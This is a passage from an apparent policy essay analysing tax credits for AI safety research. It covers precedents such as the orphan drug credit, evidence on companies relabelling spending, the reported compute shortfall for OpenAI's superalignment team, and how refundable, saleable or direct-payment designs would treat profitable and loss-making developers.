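The supply of researchers can grow, however, because higher pay would attract more people from neighbouring fields. Developers also employ many capability researchers with some of the right skills. If a credit leads those people to move to safety teams, it achieves its supporters' aim, even if the researchers' pay also rises.

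A credit for safety research alone would hardly affect the price of computing, because safety teams use a very small share of the world's AI chips. An extra dollar spent on computing should therefore buy nearly a dollar's worth of it, while the same dollar spent on salaries may buy less than a dollar's worth of research.

Higher salaries could also harm organisations that do not receive the credit. Universities, charities and government institutes owe little or no corporate tax, so they would have to match the new salaries without help or lose staff. Some of these organisations test developers' models independently. If the credit led an experienced evaluator to leave one of them for a developer, the evaluator's work would count as new safety research at the developer, but the total amount of safety research would not increase, and the public would lose an independent check.

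### The orphan drug credit

The closest precedent for a targeted credit is the orphan drug credit, which Congress created in 1983. A drug generally qualifies if it treats a disease that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. The credit originally covered 50 percent of clinical testing costs, and Congress cut it to the current 25 percent starting in 2018.

Arbel cites the hundreds of orphan drugs approved in the decades after the Orphan Drug Act as evidence that the credit redirected research in rich companies. By the Food and Drug Administration's count, companies had brought fewer than ten such drugs to market in the decade before the act.

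The number of orphan drug approvals doesn't isolate the effect of the Orphan Drug Act's tax credit, because the Act also gave the maker of an orphan drug seven years without competition from the same drug for the same disease. That protection can be worth far more than the credit. If a company spends $80 million on trials and then earns $300 million a year from sales of the drug, a 50 percent credit is worth $40 million, while each extra year of protected sales could bring in several times as much. Advances in genetics over the same period also made it easier to find treatments for rare diseases.

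Clinical trials are more informative here than a count of approvals. Wesley Yin's *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (2008) examined new trials for a large set of rare diseases. The Orphan Drug Act led to a lasting increase in trials for the more common of these diseases, but had a weaker effect on the rarest. This supports the claim that the Act drew research towards neglected diseases. However, the study does not separate the effect of the tax credit from that of market exclusivity, or show that the extra research was diverted from rich companies' other projects. Some of it may have come from small biotechnology firms that found it easier to attract investors.

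The cut in 2018 was closer to a test of the credit alone, because the period of protection stayed the same. It raised the cost of a dollar of trials from 50 cents to 75 cents, before other taxes. With an elasticity of 1, spending on trials would fall by a third. Yet orphan drugs have continued to make up roughly half of the new drugs the agency approves each year. Trials take years, so many of these drugs were in development before the cut, and more drugs might have reached patients without the cut. Still, there is little sign that the industry depended on the higher rate.

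Critics also object that companies divide common diseases into rare ones. A cancer might affect 500,000 people, far too many to qualify, but a company could seek orphan status for the 60,000 whose tumours have a particular mutation. If trials for that group cost $80 million, the credit at today's rate is worth $20 million. The rule therefore rewards the company for defining the disease narrowly, even though the agency requires a reason why the drug would not suit other patients. Sometimes the division makes medical sense because the drug works only in that group.

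Another complaint is that companies collect the benefits for drugs they would have developed anyway. In March 2020, the agency gave orphan status to remdesivir, which the drug company Gilead was testing against Covid-19. Fewer than 200,000 Americans had the disease then, but the number was widely expected to grow, so Gilead had a market for the drug without a rare-disease subsidy. Gilead asked the agency to withdraw the status within days, after public criticism.

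A safety credit would be open to both complaints, with weaker protection against them. The Food and Drug Administration can at least count patients, but no similar number separates safety research from a developer's other work. A company could present the part of a training project that reduces harmful answers as a separate safety study, much as a drug company presents a group of patients as having a separate disease.

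Arbel's claim about rich companies therefore remains unproven. A targeted credit could plausibly change which projects they choose, and the studies of general credits do not contradict this, because those credits made all research cheaper at once. But a drug company that accepted the orphan credit could also expect years of protected sales, while a developer that publishes a method for detecting deception has nothing comparable to sell. Yin found the weakest response for the diseases with the fewest patients, where the possible revenue was smallest. Safety research with little commercial value may be equally hard to encourage with a credit that pays only part of its cost.

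## Relabelled spending and safety-washing

A developer can respond to a safety credit by changing its accounts instead of its research. Relabelling means reporting ordinary spending under a category that earns a subsidy. Safety-washing is the broader practice of presenting ordinary or capability work as a contribution to safety, whether or not it earns a subsidy. Both can make a credit look successful, because reported safety work grows while the research stays the same.

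### False claims, reclassified work and worthless work

Suppose a developer spends $40 million a year training a chatbot with people's ratings of its answers, and has never called this safety work. Congress then introduces a 25 percent tax credit for safety work.

A developer could commit fraud by claiming the wages of safety researchers who spent the year building a sales tool. An auditor with access to the staff records has a good chance of proving it.

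The developer could also reclassify the training in good faith. Some of the ratings teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, and if the law defines alignment loosely, the developer's lawyers may believe that all $40 million qualifies. The government then pays $10 million for work that would have happened anyway. If the lawyers are right, no audit will recover the money, and only a tighter definition of qualifying expenditure would help.

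The developer could also pay for new safety research that nobody needs, such as another version of a test that every model already passes. A plain 25 percent credit isn't enough to make this worthwhile without some other reward, since the developer still pays 75 cents of each dollar. For example, a $1 million study that brings $800,000 worth of good publicity is worth doing only with the credit. The temptation is much greater if a developer must exceed last year's spending to claim anything, because a worthless $1 million study could then qualify it for a $10 million credit.

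### The Chinese tax threshold

The most detailed measurement of relabelling comes from *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021). The paper studied InnoCom, a programme that lowers a company's tax rate if its research spending reaches a set share of sales. Since 2008, qualifying companies have paid 15 percent instead of 25 percent. The threshold was 3 percent of sales for large companies, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 6 percent for small ones. Companies also had to apply, pass a special audit and meet conditions on their staff and products.

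A large company with sales of 1 billion yuan and a taxable profit of 100 million pays 25 million in tax if it reports 29 million yuan of research. If it reports 30 million, it can qualify for the lower rate and pay 15 million. Relabelling 1 million yuan of office costs as research would therefore save it 10 million.

Chen and colleagues used the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing companies a year from 2008 to 2011. In each size group, many companies reported research spending just above that group's threshold, with no cluster at the other groups' thresholds. Large foreign-owned companies, which had separate low tax rates until 2008, showed no cluster before the reform and a clear one at 3 percent afterwards. This pattern is hard to explain by anything except the tax break. Among large companies close enough to the threshold to respond, reported research spending was about 25 percent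 higher in 2011 than it would have been without the programme.

Chinese accounting rules helped to show how much of the increase was real, because they class research as an administrative expense, alongside office salaries, business travel and equipment. If a company relabels a travel bill as research, its reported research spending rises and its other administrative expenses fall. These other expenses dropped sharply at each threshold. In large companies the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues found no similar drop in other kinds of cost, and no sign that companies were understating their sales to reach the threshold.

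The drop alone is not proof, because companies that chose to qualify may have differed from the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company weighs the tax saving against the cost of real research and the risk of punishment for relabelling. They fitted it to the data on large companies and estimated that 24.2 percent of the research that companies reported in response to the programme was relabelled spending. The share ranged from 4.3 percent at the tenth percentile to 42.3 percent at the ninetieth, and companies with poor research opportunities relabelled the most. But the programme also increased real research, by 16.4 percent at the median company.

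The 24.2 percent depends on the model and on how well China enforced its tax law, so it is not a forecast for American AI developers. The method would also be harder to apply to them. If a developer relabels capability research as safety research, its reported safety spending rises and its other reported research spending falls. The same happens if the developer moves people and chips to safety, which is the purpose of the credit. An economist with only the accounts could not tell which had happened.

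### Why a threshold can beat a credit

Chen and colleagues also used their model to compare the Chinese threshold with an American-style credit of 20 percent on research above a base amount. For each policy, they calculated the ratio of lost tax revenue to added real research. The ratio was 2.5 for the threshold. For the credit, it was about 0.15 if companies reported honestly, but 4.13 if they relabelled as much as they did under the threshold. The two policies have the same ratio when 13.85 percent of the research reported under the credit is relabelled.

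Relabelling can make the credit much more expensive per dollar of research it adds. Suppose a company spends $100 million on research, and a 20 percent credit on spending above that base leads it to spend $102 million. If it reports honestly, it receives $400,000, or 20 cents per dollar of added research. If relabelled costs make up 24 percent of what it reports, it reports $134.2 million and receives $6.8 million, or $3.42 per added dollar.

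The argument for the threshold is that it is easier to enforce. Only companies that apply for the lower rate need a close audit, whereas a credit open to every company gives auditors more companies to check and makes relabelling less risky. Chen and colleagues assumed this weaker enforcement rather than measuring it. When they made the risk of punishment under the credit as high as under the threshold, no companies in the model relabelled and the credit was the better policy.

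A safety credit for frontier developers would have only a handful of claimants, so the government could examine every claim. It would then have little reason to set a qualifying threshold. A threshold would also let any developer just below it gain a large reward by relabelling a little spending as safety work.

A fixed base gives honest developers the strongest incentive, but it also rewards relabelling the most. Under a fixed base, relabelling $10 million a year would earn a developer $2.5 million every year. If the base were the previous year's spending, the same relabelling would earn $2.5 million only once, because the relabelled spending would raise the base in later years.

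### Error and fraud in British research relief

HMRC, the British tax authority, at first underestimated how much error and fraud in its research tax reliefs cost. Its first estimate for 2020–21 was £336 million, but after auditing a random sample of claims it raised the figure to £1.1 billion (MoneyAge, *HMRC reports £1.1bn in tax relief error and fraud estimates*). *Error and fraud in R&D tax credits* (haskelecon, 2026) summarises findings that about half of all claims broke the rules in some way.

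HMRC uses "error and fraud" for everything from an honest mistake to a deliberate lie. A common example is a claim for spending that was not part of any qualifying research. The figures therefore measure incorrect claims, only some of which were dishonest.

The original estimate for the next year, 2021–22, also proved far too low. International Tax Review's *HMRC sends ‘nudge’ letters to 2,000 companies over R&D tax fraud* gives that estimate, and Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) gives the later one. HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* has the newest figures, for 2023–24.

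| Tax year | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Later estimate as a share of relief |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020–21 | £336 million | £1.1 billion | 16.7% |
| 2021–22 | £469 million | £1.34 billion | 17.6% |
| 2022–23 | £1.05 billion | £759 million | 9.9% |
| 2023–24 | £497 million | £493 million | 6.4% |

Small companies made most of the incorrect claims. TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* puts the rate of fraud and error in the small-company scheme at 24.4 percent for 2020–21. It attributes this to "claims farms", largely unregulated advisers who pressed businesses to claim and took a percentage of the relief. Losses probably began well before HMRC looked for them. Tax Policy Associates' *The UK has lost up to £10bn* (2024) assumes no error or fraud in 2013–14 and a steady rise until the first random audits. Nobody audited a random sample in those years, so this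 is a reasoned guess.

In response, the government has required companies since 2023 to file an additional information form with their claims. For accounting periods that began in April 2024 or later, it also merged the large-company scheme with most of the small-company one and changed the rates of relief. HMRC continues its random audits. Its provisional estimate of losses for 2025–26 is 5.3 percent, or £475 million, and it attributes the expected improvement to the form and the new schemes. The reforms came too close together to tell from the figures which had the most effect. The decline is also uncertain, because the true rate for 2023–24 could be from 3.8 to 11.1 percent. In July 2026, the government's auditor still considered the losses large enough to qualify its opinion on HMRC's accounts.

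For 2025–26, HMRC's provisional rate is 11 percent for smaller companies and 1.3 percent for large ones. The low rate for large companies is encouraging, since frontier developers are large and employ good tax advisers. But the figures count only claims that break the rules, so they exclude companies that reclassify their work within the rules or do pointless research.

The American evidence is thinner. Chen and colleagues cite warnings about relabelling dating back to 1984, three years after Congress created the research credit, including a 2009 warning from the Government Accountability Office. The current dispute over Meta's claim for data-centre equipment shows how much can depend on classification. The 2022 change in the research deduction gave companies the opposite incentive, to label research as ordinary costs, because they could still deduct many of those at once. Some of the fall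 in research that Cowx and colleagues measured that year could therefore be relabelling.

### When relabelling pays

Let *G* be the credit that a developer gets by relabelling, *p* the probability that an audit leads the IRS to reject the claim, and *f* the penalty as a fraction of the credit. If the claim survives, the developer keeps *G*. If it fails, the developer repays the credit and owes a further *fG*. Its expected gain is

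(1 − *p*)*G* − *pfG* = *G*[1 − *p*(1 + *f*)],

so relabelling pays whenever *p*(1 + *f*) is less than 1.

If the IRS had a 10 percent chance of rejecting the claim and charged a 20 percent penalty, a developer that relabelled $40 million of training to get a $10 million credit would expect to lose 12 percent of the credit and keep $8.8 million. To deter it with the same penalty, the IRS would have to reject more than 83 percent of such claims. If the chance of rejection stayed at 10 percent, the penalty would have to exceed nine times the credit.

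More audits are not enough if auditors cannot recognise relabelled work. Suppose the IRS examines every safety claim but can prove only 30 percent of relabelling cases. The expected loss is then 36 percent of the gain, and relabelling still pays.

Honest reclassification is even harder to deter. If the developer's reading of the law was reasonable, the IRS may take back the credit without charging a penalty. When *f* is zero, any claim with a chance of success is worth making, before counting the cost of preparing it.

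### Would a rich laboratory bother?

Arbel accepts that the most serious objection to a safety credit is the difficulty of telling safety work from capability work, partly because many safety benchmarks also track general capability. But Arbel doubts that laboratories would exploit this difficulty. Arbel argues that laboratories already have all the incentive they need to invest in capability, so it would be "economically irrational" to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy, especially at the risk of their reputations.

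A tax credit can give a laboratory reason to relabel its spending even when the credit is too small to change its research. A laboratory that spends billions on capability is unlikely to rearrange its projects for $10 million, but relabelling leaves every researcher and chip in place and only requires the tax department to describe the work differently. If that takes $500,000 of advisers' time and produces a $10 million credit, the developer gets back twenty times what it spent, which is worthwhile even for a wealthy company.

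The argument from reputation is better, at least against fraud. In the example with an expected gain of $8.8 million and a 10 percent chance of detection, exposure would have to cost the developer more than $88 million to deter it. A proven fraud in the name of safety might well cost a leading laboratory that much in lost staff and customers. A disagreement with the IRS over whether some training counts as alignment probably would not, and the public might never hear of it because tax returns are confidential. Arbel's reply therefore works for false claims and worthless projects but not for the reclassification of existing work, which is likely to be the most expensive of the three.

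### What OpenAI's superalignment team received

Even a safety research team may have far fewer resources than its name suggests. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised to spend four years on the problem and devote 20 percent of its existing computing power to it.

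Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to that and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, less than a year into its planned four years. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions.

Arbel's figure of 1 to 2 percent matches the range in a *New Yorker* investigation from April 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who worked on or closely with the team gave that range, and one researcher added that most of the team's computing was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for profitable work, but the company disputes this.

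The size of the shortfall is uncertain. OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had in July 2023, while the later figure is a share of its total computing power. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or a little at first and most in the fourth year. If it meant 5 percent a year and OpenAI's total had doubled, the team would have been owed only 2.5 percent of the new total. OpenAI also said in the announcement that many teams would contribute, so it could have counted other teams' work towards the 20 percent. The sources are all anonymous, but they agree the team got much less than it expected.

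A tax credit would pay for the computing a team used, not what its employer had promised, so OpenAI could not have claimed it for the missing chips. But the case shows why an auditor needs usage records as well as a team's name and budget. The records should also identify the type of chip, because if the law credited every chip-hour at a standard $2, an hour on the oldest cluster would earn as much as an hour on the newest.

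### Remedies

The simplest protection is attestation, in which a senior employee signs a statement that the claim is accurate. This makes a false claim riskier for the signer. The British information form serves a similar purpose by making companies explain their claims. Attestation does little to prevent honest reclassification, because the signer believes the statement.

If staff log the hours they spend on each project and a computing cluster records which team ran each job, an auditor can check those records. Records made at the time are more reliable than a manager's estimate at the end of the year. The auditor can also check a sample instead of reading every record. If 5 percent of a developer's jobs carry a false safety label, a random sample of 50 jobs has a 92 percent chance of including at least one of them. The auditor still has to recognise the mislabelled job, and the developer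 chooses the labels.

Publication is most useful for exposing worthless work, since other researchers can judge whether a study taught them anything. It reveals little about what the study cost. A developer could publish a sound paper that cost $1 million and charge $10 million to the project. Much security work is also unsuitable for publication, and publishing gives a company that wants to look responsible another chance to advertise.

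Technical reviewers address the weakness that most favours relabelling, which is the low chance that an audit will find it. Narotzki, reviewing Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's draft, notes that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge AI claims and may need outside help. With so few claimants, this help would be affordable. Twenty reviewers at $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year, less than the credit on one $40 million budget. But reviewers alone would not be enough. If they caught 60 percent of relabelling, a penalty of 20 percent of the credit would still leave the developer with an expected gain of 28 percent of the credit. A penalty equal to the credit would turn that into an expected loss.

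A clawback lets the government recover a credit years after paying it. The draft would apply one to companies whose AI systems cause significant safety failures after receiving tax benefits. This gives developers a reason to prevent failures, but it is a poor way to detect relabelling, because honest research can fail and a developer that relabelled all its spending may still avoid a significant failure. It could also make developers slower to report accidents. A clawback for claims later found to be inaccurate would address relabelling more directly. If the IRS had a 10 percent chance of detecting a false claim in each of six years, the overall chance would be 47 percent. With a 20 percent penalty on top of repayment, the expected loss would rise from 12 percent of the gain over one year to 56 percent over six.

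The most useful protection against honest reclassification may be section 41's existing rule that a company must count its spending in the base years in the same way as in the current year. Suppose a developer has a fixed base of $40 million and decides that another $40 million of feedback training is also safety research. Without the rule, its credit rises by $10 million. With the rule, the developer must also add its base-year feedback training to the base, and if that training cost $40 million too, the credit does not change. The rule works only for a credit with a base, and only if the developer has kept records from the years before the credit began.

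## Credits for developers that owe no tax

A nonrefundable credit may be worth little to a developer with losses, even if its safety research is real, because the developer has to carry the credit forward until it has taxable profits.

Suppose a developer earns a $10 million credit this year but will not owe tax for five years. At a 10 percent discount rate, the credit is worth $6.2 million today ($10 million divided by 1.1⁵). The delay effectively reduces a 25 percent credit to 15.5 percent. A ten-year wait reduces the credit's value to $3.9 million, and a 20-year wait, the longest the law allows, reduces it to $1.5 million. The developer may also never earn enough profit to owe tax. If it has a 60 percent chance of owing tax in year five and no chance later, the credit is worth $3.7 million today.

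The government saves less from the delay than the developer loses. If the government can borrow at 4 percent, paying $10 million in five years costs it $8.2 million in today's money. An immediate cash payment of $7 million would leave both better off.

The wait ends when the company has taxable income, even if it still has old losses to deduct. Losses carried forward can cancel at most 80 percent of a later year's taxable income. A developer that earns $10 billion after years of losses therefore owes tax on at least $2 billion, which comes to $420 million. Under the general cap, business credits can offset about three quarters of that, or $315 million. But companies have to use their oldest credits first. If the developer has $1 billion of ordinary research credits from earlier years, it might not be able to use its safety credit for another three years.

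### Accounting profit and taxable income

Tax returns are confidential, so outsiders have to infer a developer's tax position from its published accounts. These can be misleading in both directions.

Equipment causes one of the largest differences between reported profit and taxable income. Suppose a developer buys $10 billion of chips that will last five years, and earns $6 billion in the first year before counting their cost. Its accounts spread the cost over the five years, so they show a first-year profit of $4 billion. The 2025 tax law lets it deduct the full $10 billion at once, which gives it a tax loss of $4 billion.

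Research costs cause a smaller difference because companies usually deduct them immediately in their accounts too. But many companies still have undeducted costs from 2022 to 2024. Compute Law Blog explains that they can deduct all of these in the first tax year after 2024 or spread them over two years, so some will have an extra deduction in 2026. Foreign research has the opposite effect because companies must still deduct its costs over 15 years.

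Some accounting losses have little effect on a company's tax. When a company's value rises, notes that investors can convert into its shares become more valuable, and the company may have to record the increase as a loss. It pays out no money when this happens and generally cannot deduct the loss.

Large companies may also owe a 15 percent minimum tax based on accounting profit, which applies if their profits average more than $1 billion a year. This tax follows the tax rules for equipment, so it does not undo the benefit of buying chips. Business credits can also offset up to about three quarters of it.

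### Which developers have taxable income in 2026

OpenAI almost certainly owes no income tax. Its audited accounts show a loss of about $38.5 billion for 2025, first reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). That figure includes large non-cash losses from the company's conversion to a for-profit business. The operating loss is a better guide to tax, and *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026) puts it at $20.9 billion. OpenAI has since grown quickly without approaching a profit. *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, on revenue of about $10 billion.

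Anthropic is much closer to profitability than its headline losses suggest. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that the company lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting adjustment. The operating loss was only $693 million. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. The third-quarter loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic had a margin of 15 percent, or about $2.6 billion, on revenue of $17 billion.

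Anthropic's taxable income could be positive or negative. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, which at 4 percent would earn almost $5 billion a year in taxable interest. But it can deduct the value of shares that employees receive and part of its past losses. Tully also reports that Anthropic has begun to buy some of its own chips, after spending only $482 million on capital projects in the first half of the year. If those purchases grow, deducting them immediately could eliminate its taxable income even as its business becomes more profitable.

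xAI is part of SpaceX, so its tax position depends on the whole group. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025. It has since become profitable, with operating income of $2.79 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. But it also made $19.6 billion of capital investments in that quarter. If half of that was equipment it could deduct at once, the deduction would be more than three times its operating income. SpaceX therefore probably has an accounting profit and a tax loss. If the group does owe tax, xAI's credits can reduce the tax on profits from Starlink, the group's satellite internet business.

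Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, very likely has taxable income. It earned about $132 billion after tax in 2025 and made about $91 billion of capital investments, not all of them in equipment it could deduct at once. It could use a US safety credit immediately, but only for research in the United States. Google DeepMind's work in London would have to rely on British tax relief.

Microsoft is probably in a similar position. It earned about $102 billion in the year to June 2025 and paid about $65 billion for property and equipment. It also owns a large stake in OpenAI, but it cannot use OpenAI's credits because companies can combine their federal tax returns only if one owns at least 80 percent of the other.

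Meta is very profitable but owes little tax. It earned about $60 billion in 2025, after writing down about $16 billion of future federal tax benefits because it expected to owe the minimum tax instead. Gioino puts its tax rate at 2 percent. If its research credits already use most of what the general cap allows, Meta might have to carry a new safety credit forward, as a company with losses would.

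The figures for Alphabet and Microsoft predate the latest increases in AI investment, so the two companies' taxable income in 2026 could be much smaller than their profits. Still, Alphabet and Microsoft could probably use a nonrefundable credit now, and OpenAI and xAI probably could not. It is unclear whether Anthropic and Meta could.

A developer that owes no tax can still have plenty of cash. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, so it would not need a refund to pay for a $40 million safety programme. The reason to offer one is that without it, the same research would earn a smaller subsidy at Anthropic or OpenAI than at Alphabet, although it benefits the public just as much.

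### Cash refunds and direct payments

Haykel recognises the problem in a footnote to the 25 percent proposal and suggests that the credit could be refundable, transferable or tradeable for developers with losses, but does not choose between these options there. The choice matters even more if Congress applies the credit as an income exemption, since a company with no taxable income has nothing to exempt.

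The simplest remedy is to pay the unused part of the credit in cash. Congress did something close to this for medical research in 2010. The Qualifying Therapeutic Discovery Project programme covered 50 percent of eligible costs at companies with no more than 250 employees, which could take the money as a grant instead of a credit. The Department of Health and Human Services reviewed the projects before the Treasury paid. Congress capped the total at $1 billion, and nearly 3,000 companies shared it, so no project received more than about $244,000.

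The limit protected the budget, but companies planning their research did not know how much they would receive. A safety credit with a similar limit would be a weak incentive for the same reason. Without a limit, the cost would depend on how strictly the law defined safety research. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025. If it could label a tenth of that as safety research, a refundable 25 percent credit would cost $480 million a year for OpenAI alone.

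The credit for chip plants, in section 48D of the Internal Revenue Code, shows that the federal government will also make large payments to large companies. A chipmaker can choose to have the IRS treat the credit as tax already paid. If the company owes less than the amount of the credit, the IRS sends it the difference, so a company that owes no tax can receive the whole credit in cash.

To get the payment, the company must register the project with the IRS before it files its return. If it claims too much, it must repay the excess and usually a further 20 percent of that amount. It can also lose the credit if it makes certain large expansions of chip production in China or other countries of concern within ten years. The Congressional Budget Office expected the original 25 percent credit to cost about $24 billion over ten years, but the credit has no overall limit, so the actual cost depends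 on how much companies build.

A safety credit could copy the registration and the penalty, and replace the rule on foreign expansion with a safety condition. The company would still be paid only after it filed its tax return, which could be more than a year after it did the research. That delay is short compared with how long OpenAI would wait if it could use the credit only once it became profitable.

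### Selling the credit

A developer that owes no tax could instead sell its credit to a company that does. Companies have been able to sell certain clean-energy credits this way since 2023, under section 6418. The buyer must be unrelated to the seller, must pay cash, and cannot resell the credit. The seller owes no tax on the payment.

Sellers have typically received between 90 and 95 cents per dollar of credit. At 93 cents, a developer would get $9.3 million for a $10 million credit. The government would lose the full $10 million, and the buyer would keep the other $700,000, before either side's legal and brokerage fees.

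That $700,000 buys some protection against false claims. If the IRS later finds that the credit was too large, it generally collects the excess from the buyer, so the buyer has a reason to examine the seller's records or insist on insurance. Buyers would check a safety credit more willingly than an underfunded tax authority might. But they would care only whether the claim was legal, so they would not stop a developer from reclassifying ordinary work under a loose definition.

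New Jersey lets unprofitable technology and biotechnology companies with fewer than 225 employees in the United States sell unused research credits and tax losses to profitable companies for at least 80 percent of their value. The state limits sales to $75 million a year in total and $20 million over the life of each company. Those limits suit small biotechnology firms, but a frontier developer that earned $10 million of credit every year would reach its lifetime maximum in two years.

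### Payroll taxes

The existing payroll-tax offset for young firms has tight limits. According to Compute Law Blog, a qualifying firm can use up to $500,000 of its research credit a year against the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, for up to five years. The firm must have had no receipts before the five-year period that ends with the year of the claim.

Even a small safety company may be unable to use the full amount. In 2026, an employer owes about $15,800 of these taxes on a researcher paid $300,000, so a start-up with ten such researchers owes about $158,000. A 25 percent credit on their $3 million of pay would be worth $750,000, and the company would have to wait to use most of it.

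Congress could raise the limits enough to include frontier developers. A company with 5,000 employees paid $500,000 each owes about $93 million a year in employer payroll taxes, more than enough to absorb a $10 million credit. This might be easier to defend politically than a refund because the IRS would not have to send anyone a cheque, although it would cost the government the same amount. The method would work less well for a laboratory that used thousands of AI agents and few people, because AI agents' work incurs no payroll tax.

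### The British payable credit

The United Kingdom pays companies for research whether or not they make a profit. Its main scheme gives a taxable credit worth 20 percent of qualifying expenditure. A profitable company that pays the main 25 percent corporation tax rate keeps 15 percent after tax. A company with losses receives 16.2 percent in cash, because the scheme deducts tax at 19 percent. Small companies with losses can get about 27 percent if research makes up at least 30 percent of their spending.

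The scheme limits most cash payments to £20,000 plus three times what the company owes in payroll taxes. This makes it hard for a shell company with no staff to collect a large payment. The limit could also reduce the payment to a real laboratory that spent nearly all its budget on computing. Companies that create their own intellectual property and buy little from related firms are exempt.

HMRC's estimates of error and fraud for 2025–26 imply that these reliefs cost about £9 billion in total, for profitable and loss-making companies combined. They are a useful model for a safety credit because their rate hardly depends on profit. The company also knows roughly what the credit will be worth when it decides whether to do the research, and can record it in its accounts as income instead of as a tax benefit that it may never use.

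### What happens when a company changes hands

If a developer never becomes profitable, Sections 382 and 383 of the Internal Revenue Code make it difficult for a richer company to buy it for its credits. These sections apply when large shareholders increase their combined stake by more than 50 percentage points within three years, which can happen through a series of funding rounds as well as a takeover.

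After such a change, the company can use its old losses each year only against a limited amount of income, which is the company's value at the time of the change multiplied by an interest rate that the IRS publishes. Its old credits can offset only the tax on any of that income that the old losses don't offset. If a safety start-up is worth $200 million and the rate is 3.5 percent, the yearly limit is $7 million of income, and the tax on that is $1.47 million. If the start-up has $10 million of old credits and no old losses, its new owner will need almost seven years to use the credits. If the owner closes the business within two years, it generally cannot use them.

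For a developer worth $1 trillion, the same calculation gives a limit of $7.35 billion of tax a year, so the rule would hardly matter. The rule also doesn't apply to credits earned after a sale, so if Alphabet bought the start-up, it could immediately use any credit for the team's later safety research. A nonrefundable credit would thus make the same researchers more valuable inside a profitable company than outside one.

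### Who gains from each design

The table compares two developers that each spend $40 million on safety research. One owes plenty of tax, and the other will owe none for five years. The table discounts future credits at 10 percent for the developers and 4 percent for the government. Except for the British terms, it assumes a 25 percent credit on all spending and leaves out any lost deduction.

| Form of credit | Value to profitable developer | Value to loss-making developer | Cost to government |
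|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nonrefundable | $10 million | $6.2 million | $18.2 million |
| Nonrefundable, with $500,000 usable against payroll tax | $10 million | $6.4 million | $18.3 million |
| Nonrefundable, but saleable at 93 cents per dollar | $10 million | $9.3 million | $20 million |
| Refund or direct payment | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| British terms (20%, taxed) | $6 million | $6.5 million | $12.5 million |

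Replacing a nonrefundable credit with a refundable one costs the government an extra $1.8 million and gives the loss-making developer an extra $3.8 million. The difference between these amounts would be larger if the developer took longer to become profitable.

The difference also affects how strongly the credit favours safety over capability research. Allowing for the lost deduction but not the existing research credit, a dollar of capability research costs the profitable developer 79 cents after tax, and a dollar of safety research costs it 59 cents. The loss-making developer has to wait for its deductions too, so capability research costs it 87 cents and safety research 75 cents. Safety research is therefore 25 percent cheaper than capability research for the profitable developer but only 14 percent cheaper for the loss-making one. With a user-cost elasticity of 1, the credit would add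 $13.3 million of safety research at the profitable developer and $6.6 million at the loss-making one. A cash refund would restore the full 25 percent difference for the loss-making developer.

A nonrefundable credit therefore favours conglomerates that profit from advertising or office software over companies that mainly build AI, for no obvious safety reason. The credit would give one of the weakest incentives to OpenAI, which has one of the largest research budgets in the industry.

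The main argument against refunds is that they attract claims from companies that would gain nothing from an ordinary credit, including companies set up to make false claims. The British small-company scheme, which paid cash to loss-making firms, lost a lot of money to error and fraud. A refund limited to a few frontier developers would be much less vulnerable to these problems than one open to every small company that described its work as AI safety.

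Yet that limit would leave out many organisations that do independent safety research. Universities and charities generally owe no income tax on this work, so they have no tax to offset now or in 20 years. They also cannot use the payroll-tax rule, which excludes tax-exempt organisations. A developer can claim the credit on part of what it pays a university for research, but then the developer chooses the project.

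Direct payment could extend a safety credit to tax-exempt organizations. Since 2023, section 6417 has let charities, public universities and local governments receive certain clean-energy credits as cash. If a 25 percent safety credit worked the same way, a nonprofit evaluator that spent $10 million testing frontier models would receive $2.5 million. It would receive nothing if the credit were nonrefundable.

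## Fees on risk that are refunded for safeguards

A safety credit costs the government money whether it cuts a tax bill or pays out cash, but a feebate could reward safer developers without public money. The government would charge each developer a fee for the risk it creates, then return the revenue to the developers in proportion to their output. Developers that create less risk per unit of output than average would get back more than they paid, and riskier ones would get back less.

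Let *e* be a developer's measured risk, *q* its output and *t* the fee for each unit of risk. If *E* and *Q* are the industry's total risk and total output, the developer's net payment is

*te* − *tE*(*q*/*Q*).

Suppose each unit of risk stands for $1 million of expected harm to the public, so the government sets *t* at $1 million. The table shows the result for three developers.

| Developer | Output | Risk | Fee | Refund | Net result |
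|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 50 | 20 | $20 million | $50 million | receives $30 million |
| B | 30 | 30 | $30 million | $30 million | breaks even |
| C | 20 | 50 | $50 million | $20 million | pays $30 million |

The refunds add up to the $100 million in fees, so the government keeps nothing.

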